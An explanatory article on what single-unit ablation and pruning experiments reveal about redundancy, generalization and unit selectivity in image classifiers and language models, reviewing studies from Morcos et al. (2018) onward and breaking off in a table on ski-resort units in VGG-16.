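# Single-unit ablation and pruning studies as evidence of distributed redundancy in neural networks

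## What removing part of a network can show

Researchers often study how a trained neural network produces its outputs by disabling part of it and measuring what changes. The method resembles lesion studies in neuroscience, except that the experimenter can disable exactly one part, restore it afterwards and repeat the test thousands of times. Deleting one unit rarely changes a network's overall accuracy much, and engineers can delete large shares of a network's connections with little loss of performance. These results may suggest that networks store information redundantly across many parts, and that a few important units cannot explain how a network works. How strongly the experiments support this depends on what the researchers removed and what they measured afterwards.

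An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small, similar calculations, and the place where each calculation happens is a unit. A unit takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer before it, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results along with a constant b (the bias), and puts the total through a simple fixed function f:

h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

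The result, h, is the unit's activation for that input. A common choice of f leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives a score, or logit, to each possible answer. The possible answers are object categories for an image classifier and next words or word fragments for a language model. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights over many examples so that right answers score higher. Nobody specifies what each unit should do, so finding out takes experiments.

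A convolutional network, until recently the usual kind for images, applies each small set of weights at every position in the picture, which produces a grid of activations called a feature map. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, removed whole feature maps at a time and used "unit" for both a feature map and an ordinary neuron. Their term "single direction" means the activity of one unit or of a fixed weighted combination of units. Most language models are transformers, which contain attention layers as well as layers of ordinary units. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another, and each consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Researchers remove heads and entire layers as well as units.

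### Ablation and pruning

Ablating a unit means fixing its activation at a constant, usually zero or the unit's own average, so that it no longer depends on the input. The trained weights don't change, but fixing a unit at zero has the same effect as cutting all its outgoing connections. The choice of constant affects the result. Zero did less damage than the average in the image networks of Morcos and colleagues. It did slightly more damage than the average in the language model Mistral 7B when Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, ablated half the units in its attention layers. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain that a replacement value deletes the unit's information but can also feed misleading information to later layers. They found that in the small language model GPT-2, the least harmful constant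 caused, for the median component, only 11.1% of the loss that zero caused.

Pruning permanently removes weights or whole units, usually to make a network that needs less storage and computation. The fraction of weights removed is called the sparsity, and the list of zeros and ones that records which weights stay is called the mask. Engineers try to remove the parts that matter least, so if a network still works after losing half its weights, we learn only that some half was dispensable. This is a much weaker finding than that any half would have been. When Pochinkov and colleagues removed a randomly chosen half, Mistral's accuracy at predicting the next word fell from 60% to about 50%.

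The interpretation also depends heavily on whether the network is retrained after the cut. Without retraining, the surviving weights are unchanged, so good accuracy is evidence that they were enough for the task in the original network. With retraining, the surviving weights change and may take over work that the removed ones did. Good accuracy then shows that a network of the smaller size can do the task, but not that the original network also stored the lost information elsewhere.

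### Graceful degradation

Researchers expected networks to tolerate damage before most of these experiments were done. In the 1980s the connectionists, a group of psychologists and computer scientists, modelled the mind with networks of simple units, an approach inspired partly by the brain. Brain injury and degenerative disease tend to worsen performance gradually, and no single neuron seems essential to any mental process. The connectionists called this graceful degradation and contrasted it with a conventional computer program, in which one faulty instruction can make the whole calculation fail.

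Their models had the same property, and the reason is easiest to see in the simplest ones. Suppose four input units each carry +1 or −1 and feed one output unit through weights of size 0.25. The signs of the weights match a familiar pattern, so that pattern produces an output of 1. Silencing one input reduces the output to 0.75, which still has the right sign.

Damage soon became a research tool. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, recount how Hinton and Shallice cut connections, removed units and added noise to activations in a model of reading, and obtained errors like those of patients with acquired dyslexia. Early studies suggested that the method of damage hardly mattered. Guest and colleagues tested this by damaging two later models. In a model of routine action sequences, every method had similar effects except shrinking all the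 weights together. In a model of knowledge about objects, the method mattered more. Cutting connections and adding noise to the weights could impair different categories of object, depending on the statistics of the training examples. These modellers damaged their networks in order to produce errors, and such errors are consistent with graceful degradation, which allows damage to reduce performance.

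### Measuring the damage

Accuracy, the percentage of right answers, is the most familiar measure and the crudest. The loss is finer. For a classifier or a language model it is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so it rises as soon as the model becomes less confident in what is right. Perplexity, the usual measure for language models, is e raised to the power of that average, and lower is better. KL divergence ignores the right answer altogether and compares the damaged model with the intact one. If p(v) is the intact model's probability for answer v and q(v) the damaged model's, then

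KL = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

with the sum running over all possible answers. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call accuracy and perplexity capability metrics, because they record how good a model is, and KL divergence a distance metric, because it records how far the model has moved from the original.

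A very small network shows how differently these measures can behave. Suppose three units each add 1 to a score, and the answer is right if the score exceeds 1.5. The model's probability for the right answer is 1/(1 + e^(1.5 − score)), a standard way to turn a score into a probability. It equals one half at the threshold.

| Units removed | Score | Answer | Probability of right answer | Loss | KL divergence from intact network |
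|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | right | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | right | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1 | wrong | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0 | wrong | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.95 |

An experimenter who removed each of the three units in turn, put it back before removing the next, and recorded only accuracy would report that none of them mattered. Yet the answer depends entirely on these units, and removing any two makes it wrong. This is an example of distributed redundancy, in which several parts support the same output, so losing any one changes it little but losing several changes it a lot.

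This network is redundant only in the sense that its answer stays the same when one unit is removed. Each removal lowers the score by exactly 1, whether it is the first or the last, and no part of the network duplicates or protects another. The answer doesn't change after one removal because the score starts 1.5 above the threshold and is still 0.5 above it afterwards. Accuracy therefore stays the same, although the score, the loss and the KL divergence all change.

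### Five readings of a removal that changes nothing

One explanation for unchanged accuracy is that each of the three units makes only one of many contributions to the output, and the rest are enough when one is removed. Other explanations have quite different implications.

Removing a unit may have no effect because the unit was idle. Some units in trained networks are dead, meaning their activation is zero for every input, so fixing them at zero changes nothing. Others may be idle only during the test. For example, a unit that matters for French text can look useless when tested on English. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments that overwrite a network's internal activations, warn that such results hold only for the kind of input tested. An idle unit is spare capacity and shouldn't be counted as evidence of redundancy, because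 it made no contribution for another part to duplicate.

With duplication, two units carry the same information, and either one is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this case as an OR gate. A part C gives the right output if A or B is working, so removing just one of them changes nothing. With an AND gate, C needs both, so removing either one breaks the output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects the OR gate to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, then an effect with two independent and sufficient causes seems to have no cause. An experimenter who removes one part at a time will miss both causes, and can find them only by removing parts in groups.

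Training can encourage a network to duplicate information. Dropout, a common training technique, turns off a random fraction of the units at each step. Morcos and colleagues pointed out that a network could cope with this by copying the information in one direction to several others, with just enough copies to withstand the fraction of units dropped in training.

Duplication and voting can be hard to tell apart. If the threshold in the three-unit network were 0.5 instead of 1.5, any one unit would be enough to reach it. The units would then be duplicates instead of voters, even though their own weights and activations would be unchanged.

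In both of those cases the other units work exactly as before, but removing one part of a network can also change what other parts do. Later parts calculate from the outputs of earlier ones, so removing an early part can alter the later ones' behavior within the same forward pass (a single run of the network from input to output), sometimes in a way that offsets the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found such compensation in a language model with 7 billion weights as it completed factual statements. They measured how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the model's preferred next word, then replaced that output with the layer's output on a different prompt and measured how far the score fell. Without compensation, the fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, since the replacement may also disrupt later layers that depend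 on the missing output. For most layers and prompts it was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more than it had in the intact model, while later layers of ordinary units that had been lowering the score lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, so practice at working with missing parts cannot explain the compensation.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a formula for the amount of compensation when the ablated part is an attention head:

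self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the change in the correct word's score, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect on that score. If ablation removes a direct effect of 1.0 and the score falls by only 0.3, self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE = −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7. Heimersheim and Nanda cite about the same proportion from the Hydra experiments. Compensation of this size makes an important part look minor, but the score still drops visibly.

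The removal may still have done plenty of damage that the measure missed. The three-unit network lost two thirds of its safety margin without giving a wrong answer. In real models, accuracy can hide more than lost confidence, because it is an average and changes in opposite directions cancel. When Dutta and colleagues compressed language models, they counted flips, which are answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Most of their tests concerned quantization, which stores each weight less precisely but removes nothing. Accuracy moved by 2% at most across seven tasks, while flips reached 13.6%. When they pruned weights from the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, and when they dropped its last layers, flips also climbed steadily while accuracy on a multiple-choice exam barely moved.

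Dutta and colleagues attribute the cancelling to the margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. Wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, so they change more easily. In the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, the average margin on the exam was 0.758 for right answers and 0.434 for wrong ones, and one form of 4-bit quantization changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Enough of the changed wrong answers became right to make up for the losses, even though a random disturbance should spoil right answers more easily than it repairs wrong ones.

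Even KL divergence needs careful interpretation. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models, including pruned ones. For a given model and body of text, the share of next-word choices that changed grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. This is because a small disturbance of size ε shifts the gap between the two leading candidates in proportion to ε, whereas KL divergence, which is at its minimum when nothing has changed, grows as ε². Reducing KL divergence a hundredfold therefore reduces the number of changed choices only about tenfold. The share of changed choices at a given KL divergence also varied fourfold between models and texts, so equal KL figures from two studies can reflect quite different amounts of damage.

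## Deleting units and measuring the loss of accuracy

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind published an influential ablation study of image classifiers. They wanted to know why some networks generalize, meaning that they classify new images correctly, while others merely memorize their training images. The researchers deleted units one after another, without restoring any, until none remained, and measured accuracy as they went. They concluded that networks that generalize well depend less on single directions.

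### Correct and shuffled labels

Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, recount how researchers at Google Brain, Berkeley and DeepMind had shown that a deep network can memorize every image in its training set instead of learning what dogs, for example, have in common. Morcos and colleagues used this ability to vary how much a network memorized. They randomly shuffled a fraction of the training labels, so each category kept the same number of labels but the shuffled ones were unrelated to the images. A network can learn such labels only by memorizing them, so shuffling a larger fraction forces it to memorize more.

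The experiments used three kinds of network. The smallest had two fully connected hidden layers and was trained to classify handwritten digits from MNIST. An 11-layer convolutional network sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten categories. A 50-layer convolutional network classified photographs from ImageNet, a far larger collection, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five predictions.

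In each network, the researchers fixed one randomly chosen unit at zero, then another, and so on, and plotted accuracy against the number of units deleted (the cumulative ablation curve). They repeated this with ten random deletion orders in case the order mattered. They deleted units from every layer of the digit network, but only feature maps from the last three layers of the convolutional networks. This probably makes the convolutional networks seem more robust to deletion than they are, because in separate tests they found that deletions in early layers did more damage.

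Accuracy here means accuracy on the training images. A network trained on fully shuffled labels learns nothing that applies to new images, so it would score at chance on them even with all its units intact. Every network scored close to 100% on the training images, so all the curves start at about the same height. They end at chance, which is about 10% for ten equally common categories.

### Why memorizing networks should break sooner

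Morcos and colleagues expected the memorizing networks to be more fragile because of their description length, the amount of information needed to write down what a network has learned. A short rule for picking out dogs can cover many dog pictures. Shuffled labels follow no rule, so a network has to store them case by case. It should therefore use more of its capacity and more directions, which makes a random deletion more likely to hit something that matters.

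Two hypothetical layers have 100 units each. The first uses 10 of its units and the second uses 60, and losing any unit in use ruins the output. Deleting five units at random leaves the first layer's output intact 58% of the time and the second's less than 1% of the time. The researchers predicted this difference, but the first layer has no redundancy. It is more robust because most of its units are idle. The description-length argument therefore gives a reason to expect networks that generalize to be robust, but not to expect them to have backup units.

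As predicted, all three networks lost accuracy after fewer deletions when trained on shuffled labels, though a larger share of wrong labels didn't always mean an earlier drop. Deleting units tests only the directions that coincide with single units, so the researchers also added random noise to every unit at once in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They scaled the noise to each unit's normal variation and increased it step by step. The networks trained on shuffled labels again lost accuracy sooner.

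Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Suppose a network trained on partly shuffled labels loses its memorized details but still recognizes a dog. If the shuffled label for that picture was "plane", the answer "dog" counts as an error, but a network trained on correct labels gets credit for it.

### Networks trained only on correct labels

A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorizing them, so the result might not apply to ordinary training. To check, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks on the unmodified CIFAR-10 labels. The networks had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The five networks that generalized best kept their accuracy through more deletions than the five that generalized worst.

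Comparing all 200 required a single number for each network, and the researchers used the area under the cumulative ablation curve. If A(f) is the accuracy after deleting a fraction f of the units, then

area = ∫₀¹ A(f) df

which is the average accuracy over all amounts of deletion. A network that stays at 100% until it has lost half its units, and then drops straight to 10%, has an area of 0.55. If it drops after losing a fifth of them, the area is 0.28.

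Larger areas went with better generalization, but the 200 networks fell into clusters, with an abrupt jump in robustness between them. The researchers suggested that training might have settled on a few distinct kinds of solution. The relationship also held within clusters, including the one with high robustness and good generalization. Still, a jump between clusters is weaker evidence than a smooth trend, because a single difference in training could explain it. The learning rate is an obvious candidate, since the researchers varied it to produce networks that generalized differently.

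They also trained another set of 192 CIFAR-10 networks, using 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of images in each training step), with two networks per combination. The rank correlation between area and accuracy on new images was 0.914, where 1 would mean that both ranked the networks in the same order. They then repeatedly drew 48 combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area. It was among the five most accurate 83% of the time, compared with about 10% for a random pick, and its accuracy was on average one percentage point below the best available. In an MNIST network, the area also began to shrink at the point in training where the loss on new images began to diverge from the loss on training images. Because measuring the area requires only training images, they hoped it could replace a held-out test set when data are scarce, but they called these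 experiments a proof of principle and wanted tests on harder data.

### Dropout and batch normalization

Morcos and colleagues suspected that networks copy information across units, which would let them withstand dropout without depending less on single directions. Suppose a network keeps three copies of a memorized label in different units. Deleting 20% of the units at random destroys all three copies less than 1% of the time, so a fourth copy would help little during training with dropout at that rate. But deleting half of the units destroys all three about 12% of the time, and deleting 70% does so about 34% of the time.

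Morcos et al. (2018) trained MNIST networks at dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, on correct and on fully shuffled labels. Both groups lost almost no accuracy until the fraction of units deleted reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that, the networks trained on shuffled labels soon lost accuracy, while those trained on correct labels held up much longer. The networks trained on correct labels were about equally robust whatever their dropout rate, so redundant copies of units learned in response to dropout are unlikely to explain their robustness. Dropout did make memorization harder, as networks with higher dropout rates took longer to learn the shuffled labels and learned them less well.

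Batch normalization, another common training technique, had a clearer effect. It rescales each unit's total h before the function f:

ĥ = γ(h − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of h over the current batch of images, and γ and β are numbers that the network learns. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks with batch normalization were consistently and substantially more robust to deletion than networks without it.

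Luo, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization*, offered a mathematical explanation. An image's normalized activation ĥ depends on which other images share its batch, so it varies between training steps. For a network with one layer, they showed that this variation acts roughly like a penalty on γ², the square of the scale parameter, and that the penalty weakens as batches get larger. The part of the penalty that comes from the batch mean μ is larger for units with larger outputs, so it pushes units toward outputs of equal size and discourages the network from relying on any one unit.

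Batch normalization may make a network look robust to unit deletion simply by leaving many units idle. In *Channel Equilibrium Networks for Learning Deep Representation*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2020) found that normalization, combined with an activation function that sets negative values to zero, produces feature maps whose values are small and contribute little. In *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018) also found sparsity at the level of whole feature maps in such networks under certain training methods.

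Idle units don't explain the robustness of the 2018 networks well, though. Morcos and colleagues mention dead feature maps in the fragile networks, those without batch normalization. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) also found more active units and more informative ones in the deeper layers of CIFAR-10 networks trained with both batch normalization and dropout. These networks had only ordinary units, and they too withstood random deletion better. Amjad's group suspected that combining the two methods had increased redundancy.

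### Correlation or cause

The dropout experiment shows that robustness to deletion is not enough for generalization, because a network that has only memorized shuffled labels can tolerate the loss of a fifth of its units. Robustness might still be a useful sign of generalization, and later researchers tested whether it remains one when training varies in more ways.

Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, removed weights instead of units from 324 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each network, they found the smallest fraction of weights they could keep without raising the training loss by more than 10%. They compared this fraction with the generalization gap, the difference between accuracy on training images and on new ones. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which scores each pair of networks +1 if the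 two measures put the pair in the same order and −1 if they don't, then averages the scores. A value of 0.65 means the orders agree for about 82% of pairs, and 0 means they agree for half.

| Training setting that varied | Correlation when removing the smallest weights | Correlation when removing random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout rate | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Depth | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Width | 0.16 | 0.07 |
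| Alterations to the training images | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Pressure toward small weights | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| All settings together | 0.65 | 0.58 |

The overall correlations look strong, but mostly because of differences in dropout rate. Dropout trains a network to work with missing parts and also improves generalization, so it could produce the correlation even if neither effect causes the other. When Kuhn and colleagues took the training settings into account, they found that robustness gave little further information about the generalization gap, and they judged a direct causal link somewhat less likely as a result.

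A measure based on margins did better on both counts, with an overall correlation of 0.81. This suggests another explanation for the 2018 curves. If a network's correct answers score far above the alternatives, it can lose many units before any answer changes, whether or not it has backups, as in the three-unit example earlier. If memorized labels have narrower margins, that alone will make memorizing networks lose accuracy after fewer deletions.

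The area under the curve has also changed when generalization didn't. *AL2* (2020) proposed a training penalty and used the area as one sign of its benefits. It reports that during one stretch of training, networks with dropout performed about equally well with and without the penalty, but the area was larger with it. The paper counts this in the penalty's favor, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt that the area tracks generalization closely.

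Many other proposed predictors of generalization have had similar problems. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) criticized most papers proposing such measures for studying only a few models. They compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks and found surprising failures as well as some promising candidates. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) applied a stricter standard, requiring a measure to predict the direction of change across different training conditions and not just on average. No existing measure it tested did better than chance. A correlation of 0.914, found by varying two training settings on one small image dataset, falls far short of meeting that standard.

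The kind of damage also matters. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021), Schiff, Quanz and colleagues also summarized a whole curve, but they disturbed the images or internal activations instead of deleting units. Across 550 networks, responses to blended pairs of examples predicted generalization better than responses to random noise. In *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning* (2019), networks that lost more accuracy when pruned during training often generalized better, up to a threshold. That experiment concerns the benefits of damage followed by more training, so it doesn't contradict the 2018 result, but it makes "robust networks generalize" a poor general rule.

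Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, followed a small network as it learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. Such networks can memorize their training examples long before they generalize, a delay that researchers call grokking, so the two phases can be compared within one network under the same architecture and training settings. After about 1,000 passes through the data, when the network was only starting to generalize, switching off even a small share of its units at random lowered its accuracy. By 1,500 passes, switching off fewer than 20% had little effect, and accuracy didn't fall substantially until about half the units were off. However, the study measured accuracy on new examples, which was near zero throughout the memorizing phase, so switching off units could hardly lower it. A better test would have measured accuracy on the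 training examples before and after the network began to generalize.

### Do memorizing networks use more units?

The description-length argument rests on the premise that memorizing takes up more of a network. In *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity*, Zhao and Zhang (2021) tested a version of this premise on 80 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100 with different methods and different shares of shuffled labels. For each of the 100 categories, they ranked the units of a deep layer by how active they were on its images, then deleted them in that order.

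Deleting the most active units first made the networks that generalized well lose the category sooner than the others, the reverse of the 2018 result. Deleting the least active units first made them lose it later. These findings and the 2018 result all make sense if a network that generalizes well needs only a small group of units for each category. Random deletions will mostly miss that group, while targeted ones remove it immediately. Describing such a network as less reliant on single directions may therefore be misleading, because it may rely heavily on a smaller number of them.

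*Reason to Rote* (2025) provides some support from language models that learned reasoning tasks from data with some wrong answers. It compares circuits, the sets of parts and connections that account for a particular behavior. The circuits for recalling the wrong answers appeared to include everything in the circuits for general reasoning, and more.

A single memorized example, however, can depend on very few units. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. For each of 1,000 mislabeled and 1,000 correctly labeled training images, they removed the most important feature maps one by one until the network's answer changed. Their search favored removals that did little harm to other images. The answer changed after an average of 5.1 removals for mislabeled images and 15.7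 for correctly labeled ones. This is consistent with the fragility of memorizing networks, because thousands of memorized labels that each depend on a few feature maps can together depend on most of the network.

Maini and colleagues set aside some feature maps for memorization and activated each one only when the network trained on particular images. Switching these maps off after training cut accuracy on the mislabeled CIFAR-10 images from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on correctly labeled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, and accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. A network trained with ordinary dropout at a rate of 40% still learned 99.5% of the wrong labels.

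Evidence from language models is mixed on how separate such memories are. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), ablating as few as two in every 100,000 parameters late in training removed a sample of memorized passages from a one-billion-parameter Pythia model while preserving its loss on other text. In models up to that size, intervening on a single attention head could be enough. But *Memorization Sinks* (2025) found that confining memorization to chosen units doesn't guarantee a clean removal. The other units adapt to the memorizing ones during training, so deleting the memorizing units leaves a network that differs from one that never saw the memorized examples.

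### Redundant layers and idle ones

Morcos and colleagues set deleted units to zero for all their main curves and didn't repeat the comparison between memorizing and generalizing networks using average activations. Zero did less harm than the average in the 2018 networks, but Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this in general. Which value did less harm depended on the function f, the training method and the order of deletion. In language models, the average can do far less harm than zero. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes cutting most of the connections between a model's parts. In models with at least 410 million parameters, replacing them with zeros left accuracy below 0.4%, while averages preserved between 14% and 68% across the models tested. The image networks may have tolerated zeros because their units are often inactive, which makes zero a normal value. In other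 networks, a steep drop in accuracy may reflect a misleading replacement value more than the importance of the deleted part.

A flat curve doesn't show whether a layer has backup units or just idle ones. Amjad and colleagues found both cases within the same CIFAR-10 networks by ranking each layer's units by how informative they were and deleting from either end of the ranking. In the third hidden layer, about 70 of the 250 units were active. Deleting all the others had a negligible effect, while deleting those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify. In the fourth layer, which has 500 units, 100 of the most informative units were enough for full accuracy, but about 250 had to be deleted to destroy classification. This layer therefore had spare units that could also support classification. The 2018 curves used only random orders of deletion, so they cannot distinguish these two cases.

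## Whether a unit's selectivity predicts its importance

Random deletion shows how much of a network can be removed, but researchers who want to explain a network usually look for units that respond strongly to one recognizable thing, such as dogs in photographs or praise in reviews. They assume that the network relies on these units. Neuroscientists have studied single brain cells in much the same way since the early 20th century. Ablation can test the assumption. The first experiments found evidence against it, but they measured a network's overall performance, and later experiments found much larger effects on individual classes.

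### The selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues adapted a measure from neuroscience. For each unit they averaged the activation over all test images of each class, and for a feature map they first averaged over all positions in the map. They then computed

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the highest class average and μ_rest is the average over all the other classes. Activations in these networks cannot be negative, so the index runs from 0, for a unit with the same average for every class, to 1, for a unit that is active for only one class.

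Suppose a unit in a ten-class network has an average activation of 6 for dogs and 2 for the other nine classes. Its selectivity is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit with averages of 0.06 and 0.02 also scores 0.5, although its signal is a hundred times weaker. The index can also underrate useful units. If a unit averages 4 for each of five animal classes and 0 for each of five vehicle classes, μ_rest is 16/9, or about 1.8, and its selectivity is only 0.38, although it may be better than the first unit at telling animals from vehicles.

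Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that a unit with a little information about every class would get a low selectivity score, so they repeated their tests with mutual information. This measures how much information a unit's activation carries about the class, whether the unit favors one class or several. The results were broadly similar.

### Selective units and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues measured each unit's importance by ablating it and recording how much the loss on new images rose. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, and many highly selective units hardly mattered. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, removing selective feature maps did no more damage than removing others.

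These figures are harder to interpret for the convolutional networks, because selectivity increased from early layers to late ones while deletions did more damage in early layers. These two trends alone can produce a negative correlation when the layers are pooled. Suppose an early layer has two units with selectivity 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them individually lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points. A late layer has two units with selectivity 0.6 and 0.7, and removing them individually lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the more selective unit does more damage, but the correlation across all four units is negative.

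When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation layer by layer, most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. One likely reason is that early units detect simple features such as edges. An edge detector responds to pictures of every class, so its class selectivity is low, but every class may need it. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (Amjad et al., 2018) reports that in fully connected networks, the correlation between mutual information and damage was negative across the whole network but positive within layers, so the more informative units in a layer tended to matter more.

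Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalization, which made networks more robust to deletion, lowered the selectivity of feature maps while raising their mutual information. They took this as another reason to doubt selective units, and suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network. They warned that it "may be misleading" to explain networks through such units, or through the images that activate a unit most. However, they measured selectivity only for whole classes, and left open whether the warning applies to units that respond to features such as edges or fur.

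Some units were more important than others, but high selectivity didn't identify them. Engineers who prune networks often rank feature maps by the sum of the absolute values of their weights, which predicts fairly well how much damage removing one will do. Selectivity had no correlation with this sum in the ImageNet network and a negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network.

*Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) found that removing selective units slightly improved classification. But when the researchers removed many units together, networks that kept a mixture of selective and non-selective units did better than networks left with only one kind, so selective units contributed something that the others couldn't fully replace.

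### Damage to individual classes

Average accuracy over many classes can hide a large drop in one of them, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured the accuracy of each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs in 365 scene categories. Then they removed one unit at a time and tested the network on new images.

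One unit in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the units in that convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. A few classes improved slightly after each removal, with no apparent connection to what the unit detected.

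The overall figures are small because each class makes up such a small part of the average. If all 365 classes have the same number of test images, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by

23 / 365 = 0.06 points.

Averaged over 365 classes, even the 50-point loss for waterfalls lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points. Removing the bed unit lowers overall accuracy by 0.2 points, which corresponds to a net loss of about 0.2 × 365 = 73 points summed across classes. Youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of these.

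Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy. But it did more damage to accuracy on the class most affected, a correlation they described as particularly strong. Two members of the 2018 DeepMind team and a neuroscientist put the size of this correlation at about 0.22 and called it relatively weak in their review, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018). A rank correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the ranks. Barrett and colleagues wrote that some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

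Zhou and colleagues also removed units cumulatively. For each class, they chose at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. On average, removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect.

### The worst of 365 results

A unit's largest class drop tends to exaggerate its importance because it is the largest of 365 drops, each measured on a limited number of test images. Suppose removing a unit corrects the answer on 2% of images and makes it wrong on another 2%. In a class with 100 test images, the change in accuracy would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The largest of 365 such drops would average almost 6 points, even if the unit had no special connection to any class. With 200 images per class, the number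 Zhou and colleagues give for Places, it would average about 4 points.

Chance can hardly explain losses of 23 or 50 points, but it is less clear whether it explains the 10-point losses. For chance alone to produce a typical worst drop of 10 points, removing a unit would have to change whether about 12% of images are classified correctly with 100 images per class, or 23% with 200. That seems like a lot for one unit, but overall accuracy can't rule it out, because newly correct classifications offset new errors.

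Zhou and colleagues compared their results with a baseline that has the same bias. They randomly rotated a layer's activations so that each new coordinate mixed all the units. They then set one coordinate to zero, reversed the rotation, and again recorded the worst drop among all the classes. Removing single units produced larger worst drops than removing these random directions, so the choice of the worst class cannot explain the whole effect.

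The random-direction baseline shows that removing a unit tends to hurt particular classes more than removing a random direction does, but it doesn't show which units' drops are real. The comparison also doesn't match units and directions for activity. Removing a very active unit may change more answers in every class, which alone would make the worst drop larger.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the class hurt most by a unit's removal is not a matter of chance. They trained a simple classifier to predict that class from the unit's selectivity for each class. Trained on the units of three AlexNets, it predicted the right class for 38% of the units in two others, while a blind guess among 365 equally likely classes would be right about 0.3% of the time. But it was wrong for the other 62%, so a unit's class selectivity is an unreliable guide to which class depends on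 it most.

### The most important units for each class

A more direct way to avoid the bias is to choose the units using one set of images and measure the damage from removing them on another. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did this with VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on Places. For each class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced performance on the training images. They then removed groups of units without retraining and tested the network on new images. They scored each class by how well the network distinguished it from all the others, giving the class and the rest equal weight so that guessing would score 50%.

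For ski resorts, the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing different groups gave these results:

| Units removed | Accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts | Overall accuracy on 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
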